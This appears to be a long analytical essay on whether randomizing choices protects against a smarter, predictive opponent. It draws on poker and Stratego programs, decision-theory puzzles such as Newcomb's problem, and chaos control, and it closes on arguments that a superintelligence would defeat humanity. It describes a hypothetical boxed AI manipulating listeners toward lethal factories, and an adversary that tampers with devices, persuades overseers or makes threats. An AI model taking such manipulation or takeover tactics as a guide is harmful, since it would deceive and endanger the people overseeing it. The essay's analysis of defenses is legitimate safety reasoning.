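Randomness becomes useful again when players can't see everything, because each action then gives the opponent evidence about what is hidden. Suppose there is $100 in the pot, and one player holds a hand equally likely to be unbeatable or worthless. She may bet another $100, and her opponent can then match the bet or give up the pot. If she doesn't bet, the better hand takes the pot.

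If she bets only with the unbeatable hand, an opponent that knows this gives up whenever she bets, and she wins $50 a hand on average. If she bets every time, the opponent matches every bet, so she wins $200 half the time and loses $100 half the time, which also averages $50. But if she bets with every unbeatable hand and a random half of her worthless ones, she averages $75 whatever the opponent does. Even an opponent that knows exactly how often she bluffs can't tell from that whether she is bluffing now. *Learning to Play* (2026), a survey of game-playing programs, explains that a poker program must balance its actions so that they don't reveal too much about its cards.

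Real poker has a huge number of such situations, each with its own best odds. According to *PokerSkill* (2026), counterfactual regret minimization transformed computer poker after it was introduced in 2007. A program using this method plays against itself and calculates how much better each alternative would have done in each situation. This difference is called regret, and the program gives more probability to alternatives with higher regret. In a two-player zero-sum game, its average strategy over many rounds approaches one that no opponent can beat.

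*SpinGPT* (2025) recounts what followed. In 2015, a program called Cepheus computed a nearly perfect strategy for two-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix the bet sizes. Two years later, DeepStack beat professionals online at the far more complex no-limit version, and Libratus beat some of the world's best in a live match at a casino. In 2019, Pluribus defeated professionals in six-player games, although one of them finished roughly even. The minimax theorem doesn't cover six players, so Pluribus had no such guarantee.

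More recent programs are stronger still. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) reports that GTO Wizard's program beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer champion, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands, with a margin of error of 4.1. A big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards. Strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, but the comparison is rough because they play against other people, while GTO Wizard's program played against another program.

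The professionals were as free to randomize as the programs. A player can decide whether to bluff by glancing at the second hand of a watch, which avoids the habits people show when they try to be random unaided. But the player still has to know whether to bluff a third of the time or a tenth of the time with a given hand and bet size. Someone who could memorize the Cepheus strategy and follow it with a good random source would lose almost nothing to any opponent at limit hold'em. People lose because they can't compute or remember the right probabilities, which better randomness would not fix.

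Programs can take advantage of this without predicting individual players. *Learning to Play* notes that Libratus analysed the bet sizes its opponents used most on each day of the match, but a program can know which bets are popular without knowing when a player is bluffing. A strategy that no opponent can beat also passes up some winnings. To win as much as possible from a weak player, a program has to exploit that player's weaknesses, which makes it vulnerable to someone who only pretended to have them.

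### Stratego and the fog of war

Stratego involves far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, and the opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. A Texas hold'em player can hold 1,326 different hands, while a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways. The best human players were still ahead of the machines in 2023. At the world championship that year, DeepMind's program DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, but it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

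Sokota and colleagues then built Ataraxos, which learned by playing against itself and cost less than $8,000 to train. Over three weeks it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who had won four world championships and 15 Dutch ones. They paid him $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. They told him that the program would not adapt to his play, so he could safely keep using any weakness he found. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. At the 2025 world championship, it won 38 of 40 games against people who came to try it.

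Twenty games against one person is a small sample, but the match is unusually informative about prediction because Ataraxos had no record of Niemeijer's habits and did not learn any during play. It estimated his hidden pieces from how it would have played in his place. Only Niemeijer could adapt to his opponent, and he still lost heavily, so the program's advantage can't have come from learning his habits.

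Ataraxos relied on randomness, drawing both its starting arrangements and its moves from probabilities, and people who faced it found its pieces hard to read. In training, if its choices became too predictable too quickly, its learning stalled and it often became easy to exploit. Before each move it looked ahead and adjusted its probabilities, but limits kept them close to the ones it had learned. When Sokota and colleagues removed the limit that held it to its learned strategy, its rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 it achieved without looking ahead. Looking ahead without that limit had fitted its moves too closely to the quirks of an imagined opponent, and those moves failed against a different one.

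Sokota and colleagues note that competent players beat top players more often in Stratego than in chess, because strong play in Stratego involves so much chance. The effect may be even larger in Barrage, a faster version with eight pieces a side and more bluffing. In Barrage, a version of the program that did not look ahead beat Niemeijer by only 26 games to 21, with 3 draws. The full version won a second series by 31 to 14, with 5 draws.

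*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a similar result in an online war game. Players move simultaneously and see only the squares they own and those next to them, so each has to choose without seeing what the other is doing. An attack on one flank may be a feint to cover an army marching through the unseen part of the map. The program beat the two strongest human players, but one still won 67 of 256 games (26%) and the other 18 of 50 (36%). They did so even though each turn lasts half a second, which must favour a machine and means the scores don't measure strategy alone.

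The value of a game that treats both sides alike, such as matching pennies, is an even result. A person who knew a perfect mixed strategy for Stratego, and took each side equally often, could hold even a superintelligence to an even score on average, but nobody knows that strategy. The guard can find her strategy with a line of algebra because her game has two sites and one attack. Her protection would weaken if the real situation had too many options for her to work out the odds.

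### Whether randomizing can beat thinking harder

Some writers doubt that randomness is ever a real source of advantage. In his 2008 essay *Worse Than Random*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, imagines a lock with 160,000 possible combinations and a lockpicker who enters 0-0-0-0 over and over. Entering random combinations would work much better, but only because the first method ignores the information from each failure. A lockpicker who uses that information can try every combination in order, which takes about 80,000 attempts on average. The random method takes 160,000 because it repeats combinations that have already failed.

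Generalizing from the lock, Yudkowsky argues that if adding randomness improves a method, some step must have been doing worse than chance, and anyone who knows which step should be able to replace it with something better than chance. In a follow-up, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, he writes that when he reads of a randomized method beating an ordinary one, he is instantly suspicious and looks for what is stupid about the ordinary one.

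He allows two exceptions. Using all the available knowledge may take more computation than it is worth, and an opponent may be trying to outthink the person who chooses. In the second case, he writes, "entropy can act as an antidote to intelligence". The guard's problem is a clear example. If she tried the sites in a clever order instead of drawing at random, her opponent could work out the order.

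Aaronson took the other side in a debate with Yudkowsky, but they agree that randomness never helps when the probabilities of the possible situations are fixed. *The Power of Noise*, an essay that largely supports Aaronson, quotes him as saying that this is provable. For example, suppose the guard is convinced that the opponent will attack the north with probability *q*. Her average loss would be 1 − *q* if she stayed north and 3*q* if she stayed south. The average loss from any random draw between the sites lies between these two figures, so one of the sites is always at least as good as the draw. When *q* is exactly 0.25, all three options have an average loss of 0.75.

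This argument against using the coin assumes that *q* stays the same whatever she does. If she settles on the north, an opponent that can foresee this will attack the south for certain. Her coin is valuable because the opponent's plan depends on what it expects her to do.

*The Power of Noise* argues that such situations are common. Randomizing at rock-paper-scissors helps even against an opponent who is only slightly better at the game. The essay also gives examples with no opponent. Suppose a seller values an item at $800 and a buyer values it at $1,000 but has only $500. The buyer can pay $450 for a 50% chance of getting the item, which leaves each of them $50 better off on average. In medical and economic trials, randomly assigning people to groups keeps unknown differences between them from systematically favouring one group.

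Readers of the essay replied that an event both sides consider equally likely would work as well as true randomness, and that even against an opponent, a choice only has to be unpredictable to that opponent. That seems right, and the coin under the cup illustrates the same point. Randomness is therefore one way of being unpredictable, though it may be the only reliable way against a superintelligence.

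Whether randomness helps with computing is harder to settle. A reader commenting on *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* accepts that randomness adds no information but points out that it makes many calculations feasible, such as testing for prime numbers. It is an open problem whether every fast randomized method has a fast non-random counterpart. Most experts expect that it does, which would favour Yudkowsky. An agent with unlimited computing power wouldn't need such shortcuts, so a superintelligence would have reason to randomize mainly against opponents it can't fully predict or control.

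### Renting, buying and seeing the draw

Computer scientists have studied this question in problems where someone must act before knowing what will be needed later. They call methods for such problems online algorithms, and they judge a method by the ratio of its cost to the lowest cost possible in hindsight. They imagine an adversary who chooses future events to make this ratio as high as possible.

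In the rent-or-buy problem, a person needs a machine for an unknown length of time, and buying it costs as much as renting it for 100 days. Someone who rents for 100 days and then buys never pays more than twice the lowest possible cost. In the worst case, the need ends just after the purchase, and the person has paid the equivalent of 200 days' rent when 100 would have been enough. Other fixed plans can do worse. If the person buys on day 50 and the need ends at once, they pay 150 days' rent instead of 50, three times the lowest possible cost. Waiting until day 150 to buy can cost 2.5 times the lowest possible amount.

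Drawing the day of purchase at random lowers the ratio. Measure time in units of 100 days, so that both the purchase price and the break-even time are 1, and choose the time *x* between 0 and 1 with probability density *e*ˣ/(*e* − 1). Later times are then somewhat likelier than earlier ones. Suppose the need lasts for a time *t* of no more than 1. A person who has already bought at time *x* has paid *x* + 1, and one who is still renting has paid *t*. The average cost is

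∫₀ᵗ (*x* + 1) *e*ˣ/(*e* − 1) d*x* + *t* ∫ₜ¹ *e*ˣ/(*e* − 1) d*x* = *t* · *e*/(*e* − 1)

The lowest possible cost is *t*, so the ratio is *e*/(*e* − 1), or about 1.58, for every such *t*. If the need lasts longer, the ratio is the same, because the person has bought by then and the best plan in hindsight was to buy at the start. As in the guard's game, the odds make all the adversary's choices equally good, so knowing the odds doesn't help it.

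The figure of 1.58 holds only if the adversary decides how long the need lasts without seeing the draw. Suppose instead that it can watch the person and end the need as soon as they buy. A person who buys at time *x* has then paid *x* + 1 for something that could have cost *x*. Since *x* is never more than 1, the ratio is at least 2 on every draw. Randomizing no longer helps, even though the adversary predicted nothing and only reacted to what it saw.

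This example supports both sides of the dispute. If a person knows how likely each length of time is, choosing a random day of purchase is no better than choosing the best fixed day, as Yudkowsky would expect. Randomizing helps if an opponent chooses the length knowing the person's method but not the result of the draw. If the opponent sees the result before choosing, randomizing doesn't help.

### Paying Death's price for a coin

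The guard may still wonder at dusk why she should bother using the atom, since her opponent has already committed its forces and nothing she does now can move them. Philosophers argue about a very similar case from Arif Ahmed's 2014 paper "Dicing with Death".

A man in Damascus meets Death, who tells him they have an appointment tomorrow. Death is extremely good at predicting people and has already written in his book the city where he expects the man to be, either Damascus or Aleppo. He can't change the entry, and the man will live if he is in the other city. A merchant then offers, for a small fee, to toss a coin that will decide where the man goes. Death can foresee whether the man will accept the offer but not how the coin will land.

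Most people would pay. Without the coin, the man is almost certain to die, and with it he has an even chance. Ahmed's target is causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it would bring about. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, sets out Ahmed's calculation with survival worth 10 and a fee of Δ. If *a* is the probability the man gives to Death being in Aleppo, the theory values his options as follows:

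- going to Aleppo: 10(1 − *a*)
- staying in Damascus: 10*a*
- tossing the coin: 5 − Δ

The first two values add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and the coin always looks like a waste of money. Aaronson's point about fixed probabilities uses the same arithmetic. It fails for the man in the same way, because it treats Death's location as unconnected to his choice.

The rival view, evidential decision theory, evaluates an act by what a person should expect on learning that they had done it. It recommends the coin, because people who toss it tend to survive. In the version in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017), life is worth $1,000 and the coin costs $1. Causal decision theory therefore values the coin at $499 and at least one free option at $500 or more, so it recommends against the coin. Soares and Levinstein find it hard to believe that even firm defenders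 of causal decision theory would refuse the coin. They reject the evidential view too, because it also recommends acts that are merely correlated with good news. They propose that the man should choose as if he were setting the output of his own decision procedure, which Death has in effect copied. On that view he buys the coin, though they admit that they have no full theory of what it means to suppose that a procedure gave a different output.

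Defenders of causal decision theory reply that Ahmed stops the man's reasoning too early. Once he leans towards Damascus, he has reason to think Death is there, which makes Aleppo look better, and leaning towards Aleppo has the opposite effect. His reasoning settles only when he leans equally towards both, and then something in him has to break the tie. A blog post that shares Ahmed's title, *Dicing with death*, argues that the answer depends on whether Death can foresee how the tie will break. It works through the four possibilities, with *d* for the fee.

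| What Death can predict | Average score, causal theory | Average score, evidential theory |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − *d* |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − *d* |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The causal theory does better in the first two cases, and Ahmed's example relies on the third. The post argues that the theory doesn't recommend that the man stay undecided in that case, because indecision now means certain death and any definite choice looks better. But once he settles on a choice, an alternative looks better still. The post concludes that the theory may have no stable advice, and that tossing the coin is the best of the unstable options. It also questions whether people's intuition would survive a much greater sacrifice, such as losing both arms. Which row describes a real person depends on whether the brain settles close decisions by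 noise that nobody can foresee, and the evidence on that is unclear.

Others defend the theory differently. Soares and Levinstein report that James Joyce would permit the man any act once his deliberation has settled, while Frank Arntzenius thinks the theory tells him only what to believe about his own choice. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that Arntzenius's approach calculates expected results incorrectly in many such cases, and tentatively prefers Joyce's. The story also needs to explain why a predictor that foresees every human decision cannot predict a coin toss, and Lu argues that supplying the explanation makes the intuition in favour of paying much less secure. Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, observes that counterexamples of this kind have not persuaded most of the theory's supporters, and regards the dispute as a deadlock.

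Lu's objection has less force for the guard. Her opponent can predict her deliberation because it has studied her, but physics prevents it from predicting the atom. A superintelligence would naturally have this uneven ability, which seems strange in Death. The guard still faces the man's temptation, because unless she thinks the chance of an attack on the north is exactly one in four, one site will look better to her at dusk than the draw. If she picks that site instead, she is deliberating again, and an opponent that can foresee her conclusion will exploit it.

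She can avoid the problem by installing the device and giving her deputy his orders before the opponent makes its prediction. Her decision then helps determine where the opponent strikes. Under causal decision theory, as under its rivals, she should therefore use the device as long as it costs less than the 0.25 a night it saves.

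## How an opponent can win without predicting the choice

The guard's odds hold her average loss to 0.75 a night only if her opponent has a single attack, commits it before seeing where she has gone, and can't tamper with her device, her orders or the sites. A superintelligence that can't predict the atom would naturally try to break these conditions instead. Even an unintelligent opponent could break some of them with a second force or a good view of the road.

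### Attacking both sites

Hedging means choosing a plan that works whichever option the other side takes. The guard's opponent can hedge by sending one force north and another south, so that one meets her and the other finds an empty site. If she goes north with probability 0.75, she loses the southern site, worth 1, on three nights in four and the northern site, worth 3, on the fourth. Her average loss is

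0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5

A guard who always stays in the north loses only 1 a night. The random source reduced her loss by 0.25 a night against a single attack, but increases it by 0.5 against an opponent that can attack both sites. Her best plan against that opponent is to guard the richer site every night, and it does her no harm if everyone knows it.

People deal with much of what they can't predict in the same way. A reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay pointed out that humanity copes with the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by finding ways to handle whatever comes. The online discussion of Heninger's pinball essay includes a more extreme case, in which an agent can choose either the highest possible reward or surroundings it can't predict even one step ahead. It takes the reward every time and never has to learn anything about the other option.

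Unlimited computing power doesn't give the opponent unlimited troops, though, and the coin can help the guard again if attacks use up enough of them. Suppose the opponent loses troops worth 0.8 in each attack, in the same units as the sites. If the guard always stays in the north, an attack on the south is certain to gain 1 and is worth making. If she goes north with her usual probability of 0.75, an attack on either site gains 0.75 on average, which is less than the troops lost are worth. The opponent then does best not to attack, even if it has enough troops to attack both sites. The same odds deter it completely whenever the troops lost in each attack are worth more than 0.75. If they are worth less than that, it will attack both sites.

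### Waiting for the draw

An opponent with a single force can do just as much damage if it waits to see which road the guard takes and then goes to the other site. She again loses 1.5 a night with her usual odds and 1 if she always goes north, because either way she loses the site she left open.

A robot at the University of Tokyo wins at rock-paper-scissors by reacting to the person's hand. *High-speed Human / Robot Hand Interaction System* (Katsuki, Yamakawa and Ishikawa, 2015) gives its winning rate as 100%. According to the laboratory's description, reprinted in Improbable Research's *Rock, paper, scissors, robot, monkey* (2013), a high-speed camera recognises the person's hand within a millisecond, and the robot uses the hand's shape to decide whether to play rock, paper or scissors. IBTimes UK's *Janken robot* reports that the robot forms the winning shape in 20 milliseconds, while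 a person takes 60 on average. The robot can therefore start after the person and still be ready in time.

The robot doesn't need a model of the player, unlike the programs that learned students' habits. Someone who drew every move from a radioactive source would break even against those programs but lose every round to the robot. If a sheet of cardboard separated the two hands until both had finished moving, the robot would have no advantage and would win, draw and lose about a third of its rounds each against the same player.

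The guard needs something that does the work of the cardboard, such as a covered car or a dark road, but it doesn't have to succeed every night. Suppose the opponent sees the draw on a share *w* of nights. With her usual odds, she loses 1.5 on those nights and 0.75 on the others, so her average loss is

0.75 + 0.75*w*

This stays below 1 as long as *w* is less than a third. If the opponent sees the draw more often than that, she would do better to give up the device and stay in the north. The opponent also has to see the draw early enough to use it. Forces that need an hour to move from one site to the other can't exploit a result learned half an hour before the attack.

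### Predictors that penalize a coin toss

An opponent can also react to the guard's decision to use a device, whatever the device then shows. The clearest example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1970. A person faces two boxes and may take both or only the second. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds $1 million or nothing. Beforehand, a being with an excellent record of predicting such choices put the million in the second box only if it expected the person to take only the second.

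In Martin Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Nozick set out the two arguments that make the problem hard. One favours taking only the second box, because people who do so almost always end up with $1 million, while people who take both almost always end up with $1,000. The other favours taking both, because the money is already in place and taking both brings $1,000 more whatever the second box holds. Of the first 148 readers who wrote in to resolve the problem, 89 would take only the second box and 37 would take both.

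Five readers preferred to cheat. One of them imagined a chooser who scans the boxes before touching them, on the principle from bridge that "one peek is worth two finesses". Here the person being predicted uses the robot's method. Nozick asked what would stop the being from taking the scanner into account.

*Cheating Omega*, an online post that calls the being Omega, proposes a different trick. The chooser tosses two quantum coins and takes both boxes only if both coins land tails. Omega can't foresee the tosses, so its best guess is that the person will take only the second box, which is right 75% of the time, and it puts the million there. The chooser always gets the million, plus the extra $1,000 a quarter of the time, for an average of $1,000,250. A device that chose one box only slightly more than half the time would raise the average to just under $1,000,500.

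The trick also works against a less reliable predictor. In one of the post's examples, Omega reverses 1% of its predictions at random. On average, always taking one box then earns $990,000, always taking both earns $11,000, and deciding with the two coins earns $990,250. According to the post, a simple algorithm for generating random-looking numbers would not be good enough, because a sufficiently advanced predictor could reproduce its output.

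The post's arithmetic is correct, but it depends on Omega always predicting the more likely choice. Other predictors could treat someone who tosses a coin differently. In the table, *q* is the chance that the device tells the person to take only the second box.

| What the predictor does | Average payoff | If *q* = 0.75 | If *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backs the likelier act | $1,000,000 + $1,000(1 − *q*), for *q* above 0.5 | $1,000,250 | Just under $1,000,500 if *q* is slightly above 0.5 |
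| Fills the second box with probability *q* | $1,000,000*q* + $1,000(1 − *q*) | $750,250 | $500,500 |
| Leaves the second box empty for anyone who randomizes | $1,000(1 − *q*) | $250 | $500 |

A person who is certain to take only the second box gets $1,000,000 from all three predictors. Tossing a coin does better than that only against the first predictor, and by less than $500. Against the second predictor, it can cost the person half a million dollars. The third predictor follows the rule in Nozick's own statement of the problem, and it leaves a coin-tosser worse off than someone who openly takes both boxes and collects $1,000.

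Readers of the post brought up Nozick's rule. One also suggested that Omega could remove a share of the million equal to the person's chance of taking both boxes, which would pay the same on average as the second predictor. The author replied that this was a different game, since Omega may only fill the box or leave it empty. This is a fair defence of the post, but someone facing a real predictor may not be able to limit it to those two options.

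Penalizing the coin also makes the predictor less accurate. When *q* is 0.75, a predictor that backs the more likely act is right 75% of the time. One that fills the box with probability 0.75 is right 62.5% of the time, and one that leaves it empty is right only 25% of the time. According to the post, a worse record would encourage later choosers to take both boxes. A predictor that relies on its reputation may therefore prefer to let an occasional coin-tosser keep the extra money.

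The predictor can penalize randomness only if it knows that the person will randomize and controls something the person wants. The guard's opponent probably meets the first condition, because her policy is much easier to discover than the result of her draw. If it only attacks, it doesn't meet the second, because it has nothing to withhold from her, and her using the atom doesn't make the sites any easier to take.

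But suppose the opponent would leave both sites alone if it could be sure that the guard would let its supply convoy pass. If she would let the atom decide whether to keep such a truce, the opponent has good reason not to offer one. She should therefore randomize when her opponent would gain by predicting her choice, and be as predictable as she can when she would gain by being trusted.

### Steering the process

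In his pinball essay, Heninger argued that a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. Someone disagreed in a long comment under the essay. The commenter is probably Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist whose page *Hacking Pinball High Scores* repeats several of the same examples. The commenter agrees that the ball's path is hard to predict but denies that much follows from this, because a player's skill lies in controlling the ball. Experts catch it on the flippers and send it up ramps where its path is easy to predict. Heninger describes the same strategy as a way of living with a limit on skill, but the commenter sees it as evidence that the limit hardly matters.

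According to the comment, speed, accurate prediction and strong intervention can substitute for one another. For example, the hot gas in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would escape in milliseconds if left alone. The systems that hold it in place are not very clever, but they react so fast that the gas never gets far from its intended position. Chaotic processes are hard to predict because they are sensitive to small changes, and the comment argues that this sensitivity also makes them easy to control, since a tiny push at the right moment has a large effect.

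*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed that small, well-timed changes to one adjustable setting can turn chaotic motion into regular motion. The method relies on unstable periodic orbits, which are paths that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. A chaotic process typically contains infinitely many of these orbits. Left alone, the process wanders near one, leaves it, and later comes near another.

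Caltech course notes divide the control into two stages. The controller first waits for the process to approach the chosen orbit, or directs it there, and then keeps it there with a series of delicate corrections. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* explains that the controller acts only when the process is close to the orbit and limits the size of each correction. It introduces the strategy with the motto "All stable processes, we shall predict. All unstable processes, we shall control." Others credit the idea to John von Neumann.

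The logistic map, a standard example of chaos, is simple enough to show the calculation. It turns a number *x* between 0 and 1 into the next number in a sequence by the rule

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *r* *x*ₙ (1 − *x*ₙ)

With the setting *r* at 3.9, the sequence is chaotic. If *x* is exactly 1 − 1/3.9, or about 0.7436, it repeats forever, but this orbit is unstable. A small deviation *d* becomes about −1.9*d* at the next step, so a deviation of 0.001 would grow to the scale of the whole range in about ten steps. Raising *r* by a small amount δ*r* adds about 0.19 δ*r* to the next number. The controller wants the two effects to cancel:

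−1.9*d* + 0.19 δ*r* = 0, which gives δ*r* ≈ 10*d*

If *x* is 0.001 too high, the controller raises *r* from 3.9 to 3.91 for one step. The next number is then within about two millionths of the orbit.

The controller only has to predict one step ahead for each correction, because it takes a new measurement before the next one. If it misreads *x* by 0.0001, the sequence ends up about 0.0002 off the orbit, and the controller corrects that error at the next step, before it can grow. The opponent can therefore keep a process on course for a thousand steps with measurements precise enough to predict it for only about a dozen.

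Ott and colleagues note that the method works even without equations for the process, because the controller can learn what it needs from past measurements. Later in 1990, experimenters used it on a chaotic physical system and switched between two orbits at will. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) adds that chaos allows small adjustments to produce such large changes. If a process already follows a stable orbit, small adjustments can only shift that orbit slightly.

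A vibrated pendulum needs even less information. An ordinary rigid pendulum standing on end falls over at the slightest disturbance, but it stays upright if its pivot shakes up and down fast enough. For a light rod of length *l* with a weight at the end, and a pivot that moves a small distance *a* either way, the standard condition is

*a*²ω² > 2*gl*

where ω is 2π times the number of vibrations per second and *g* is the strength of gravity. A pendulum 10 centimetres long whose pivot moves 1 centimetre either way needs about 22 vibrations a second. The motor doesn't measure the pendulum or predict its fall. The upright pendulum is only unstable, not chaotic, but the critical comment uses it as an example of how crude a successful controller can be.

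All of these methods need continued access to the process. *Almost Periodicity in Chaos* (2017) applies the method of Ott and colleagues to a logistic map that drives a larger simulated system. The control took hold at about time 53 and lasted until about time 148, when chaos returned. The first stage can also take a long time, and it takes longer when the permitted corrections are smaller.

Speed is another obstacle. In *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) consider processes that run at least as fast as the controller can measure, calculate and act. They handle this by calculating each correction one or more cycles ahead. But the controller then has to forecast again, and any measurement error grows during every extra cycle.

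The reader who suggested basing decisions on an isolated random device replied similarly to the claim that chaotic systems are easy to steer. The reader conceded that someone who knows a system well can cause a large disturbance in it, but said steering soon becomes much harder for an intruder who can't keep observing and interfering. A related reply in the same discussion said that a controller loses control of a chaotic system once it loses its connection with the system.

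Suppose the error in the pinball's path grows fivefold per bounce, as Heninger estimates, and an opponent can locate and place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre. If it can correct the path after every bounce, the error never exceeds about half a millimetre, and it can choose the exit however long the run lasts. Each correction restarts the prediction horizon. If the opponent loses access, the error grows to 1.25 centimetres three bounces after the last correction and to more than 6 centimetres after four, so it can no longer control the exit. A single push before the run would change the exit, but an opponent that couldn't predict the original exit couldn't predict the new one either.

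The critical comment is right about ordinary pinball, where the player has access to the ball throughout the game, and Heninger is wrong to treat a limit on prediction as a limit on skill. The guard's machine is different if she locks it in a room that the opponent can neither see into nor disturb, and the lock then matters as much as the number of bounces. A radioactive atom is harder for the opponent to influence, because ordinary heat and pressure have almost no effect on when a nucleus decays. The detector that registers the decay still needs the same protection as the pinball machine.

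### A biased or compromised source

An opponent that gains access to the device may be able to bias its results or read them before the guard acts, and these do different amounts of damage. Suppose a hidden bias lowers her chance of going north from 0.75 to 0.65. The opponent then attacks the north every night, and she loses an average of 3 × 0.35, or 1.05. That is slightly more than she would lose by always staying in the north without the device. An equal bias toward the north does less damage, because the opponent then attacks the poorer site and she loses an average of 0.85.

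It is worse for her if the opponent reads the result, since her loss then rises to 1.5, the same as when the opponent watches the road. Reading is also harder to detect, because a count of the results over a few hundred nights would probably reveal a bias of ten percentage points but not that the opponent was reading them.

She can make both kinds of interference less useful by combining two devices from different makers. Each device gives heads or tails, and she writes down "heads" if they agree and "tails" if they differ. If one device is fair and hidden from the opponent, the combined result is fair and hidden too, even if the opponent has set every result of the other in advance. She needs two tosses for her probability of 0.75, so she does this twice. The method fails if the opponent has compromised both devices, or if a compromised device's result can depend on the other's.

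### Changing the options or the payoffs

The guard calculated her odds for two sites, worth 3 and 1. If the opponent can change that list of targets, those odds may protect her poorly or not matter at all. Suppose she has overlooked a bridge worth 0.9. The opponent can destroy it every night and gain 0.9 each time, more than the 0.75 it would average by attacking either site. It would also gain more from any other unguarded target worth over 0.75.

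Knowing about the new target would only partly help her. If it were worth 1, like the southern site, her best plan would be to guard the north with probability 5/7 and each of the other two sites with probability 1/7. She would then lose an average of 6/7, or about 0.86, a night, whichever site the opponent attacked.

The opponent could also get the valuables moved. If two sites are worth *a* and *b* and both sides play optimally, the guard loses an average of *ab*/(*a* + *b*). If the opponent persuaded her superiors to spread the stores evenly, each site would be worth 2. The total would still be 4, but her average loss would rise from 0.75 to 1. The advice might sound prudent, and because her superiors deliberate in the ordinary way, a superintelligence might predict their response very well.

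The guard's own side can use the same method. If her superiors moved everything to the north and she stayed there, she would lose nothing to a single attack and wouldn't need a random source. When people can choose where to keep valuables, that choice may protect the valuables better than any random choice of where to guard.

The critical comment under Heninger's essay makes a similar point about hurricanes. A government can change its tax and insurance rules decades in advance so that fewer people live where hurricanes strike, even though predicting a hurricane months ahead may be impossible and steering one may be impractical. *Hacking Pinball High Scores* applies the idea to pinball, asking how someone could convince others of a high score without earning one. Its answers include changing who plays, altering the records, and redefining what counts as a high score, none of which requires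 predicting where the ball will go.

An opponent can also change the payoffs by making a threat. In a story at the end of *Cheating Omega*, Omega tells the chooser that its predictions are only quantum coin tosses, but that it has committed itself to destroying the universe if one is wrong. The chooser puts his random device away and takes one box. It doesn't occur to him until the next day that Omega may have been bluffing. He was right that Omega couldn't predict the device, but this didn't help him because Omega's threat had persuaded him not to use it.

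All of these moves require influence over people or property. Intelligence may help an opponent get that influence, but the opponent also needs somebody who will listen, or forces that can reach a new target. The guard can defend herself by regularly reviewing her options and their values, and by requiring several people whom the opponent can't easily reach to agree to any change in her orders.

### Predicting totals

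Sometimes an opponent cares only about the total over many choices. A casino can make money from roulette, and plan its budget a year ahead, without predicting any single spin. On average, the house keeps 1/37 of the money bet on red, so from a million separate one-dollar bets it can expect about $27,000, with a 95% chance of ending up between roughly $25,000 and $29,000.

The guard's choices add up in the same way. If she goes north with probability 0.75 on each of *n* nights, and the draws are independent, the number of northern nights averages 0.75*n* and has a standard deviation of

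√(*n* × 0.75 × 0.25)

Over 1,000 nights, the expected number of nights in the north is 750, with a standard deviation of about 14. The opponent can be 95% sure that she will spend between 723 and 777 nights there. If it needs to know only how much fuel her car will use, or how often an attack on the south will succeed, it can ignore the atom almost entirely. As the number of nights grows, the uncertainty shrinks relative to the total. Over a million nights, the 95% range is about 0.1% either side of the average.

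A large number of people helps an opponent in the same way as a large number of nights. If a million people each toss a fair coin to decide whether to leave a city by the north road or the south road, an opponent can't tell which way any one of them will go, but it can be 95% sure that between 499,000 and 501,000 will take the north road. This doesn't help an opponent looking for one particular person, but one that wants to block traffic or sell fuel along the road knows nearly everything it needs.

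The people leaving the city could make the total unpredictable by all following one coin flip. They would then all take the north road or all take the south road, and the opponent would have only an even chance of guessing which. But that road would be overcrowded, and an opponent that could read the coin would know where everybody was going.

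## What this shows about claims that AI would always win

The guard's coin addresses only the fear that a more intelligent opponent would know where she is about to go. Arguments about advanced AI often mix three claims: that a sufficiently advanced AI could foresee each move a person makes, that it would win any contest it entered, and, most seriously, that it would win a conflict with humanity as a whole. Someone can reject the claim about foresight and still believe that humanity would lose.

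Few people defend the claim about foresight in print. Heninger and Johnson, on their companion page for AI Impacts, describe a story in which people talk to an AI kept in a box. The AI says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice in their next conversation, which starts a chain of events ending with tiny factories powerful enough to kill everyone. They call such plans ridiculous, but they admit in a note that they found no written example and relied on oral tradition.

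An online essay, *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, comes close to claiming that AI would win any contest. It defines intelligence as the ability to choose what happens despite opposition, so people who build something more intelligent than themselves have given up control by definition. This definition doesn't settle whether a machine that merely reasons better than people would have that ability.

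In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would win against humanity as a whole. Their argument doesn't require the AI to foresee each human move.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

On the book's website, under the heading *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the chess program Stockfish as an example. If they played against it, they could easily predict that it would win, but not which moves it would make, because that would take at least as much skill as Stockfish has. They likewise expect that as an AI acting in the world gets smarter, it becomes easier to predict that it will achieve its goals, even though its next action becomes harder to predict.

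A footnote explains how someone can be sure of the result of a chess game without knowing the moves. The rules determine the consequences of every possible move, but no player can work them all out. A stronger player knows more of them, so when it makes a surprising move, the weaker player should suspect the move is good for reasons they haven't seen.

This reasoning is sound for chess, where tossing a coin doesn't help and the outcome depends almost entirely on knowledge of the position. It doesn't fully apply to contests with hidden moves. If the guard plays matching pennies by tossing a fair coin, anyone who bets on her more intelligent opponent will win only about half the bets.

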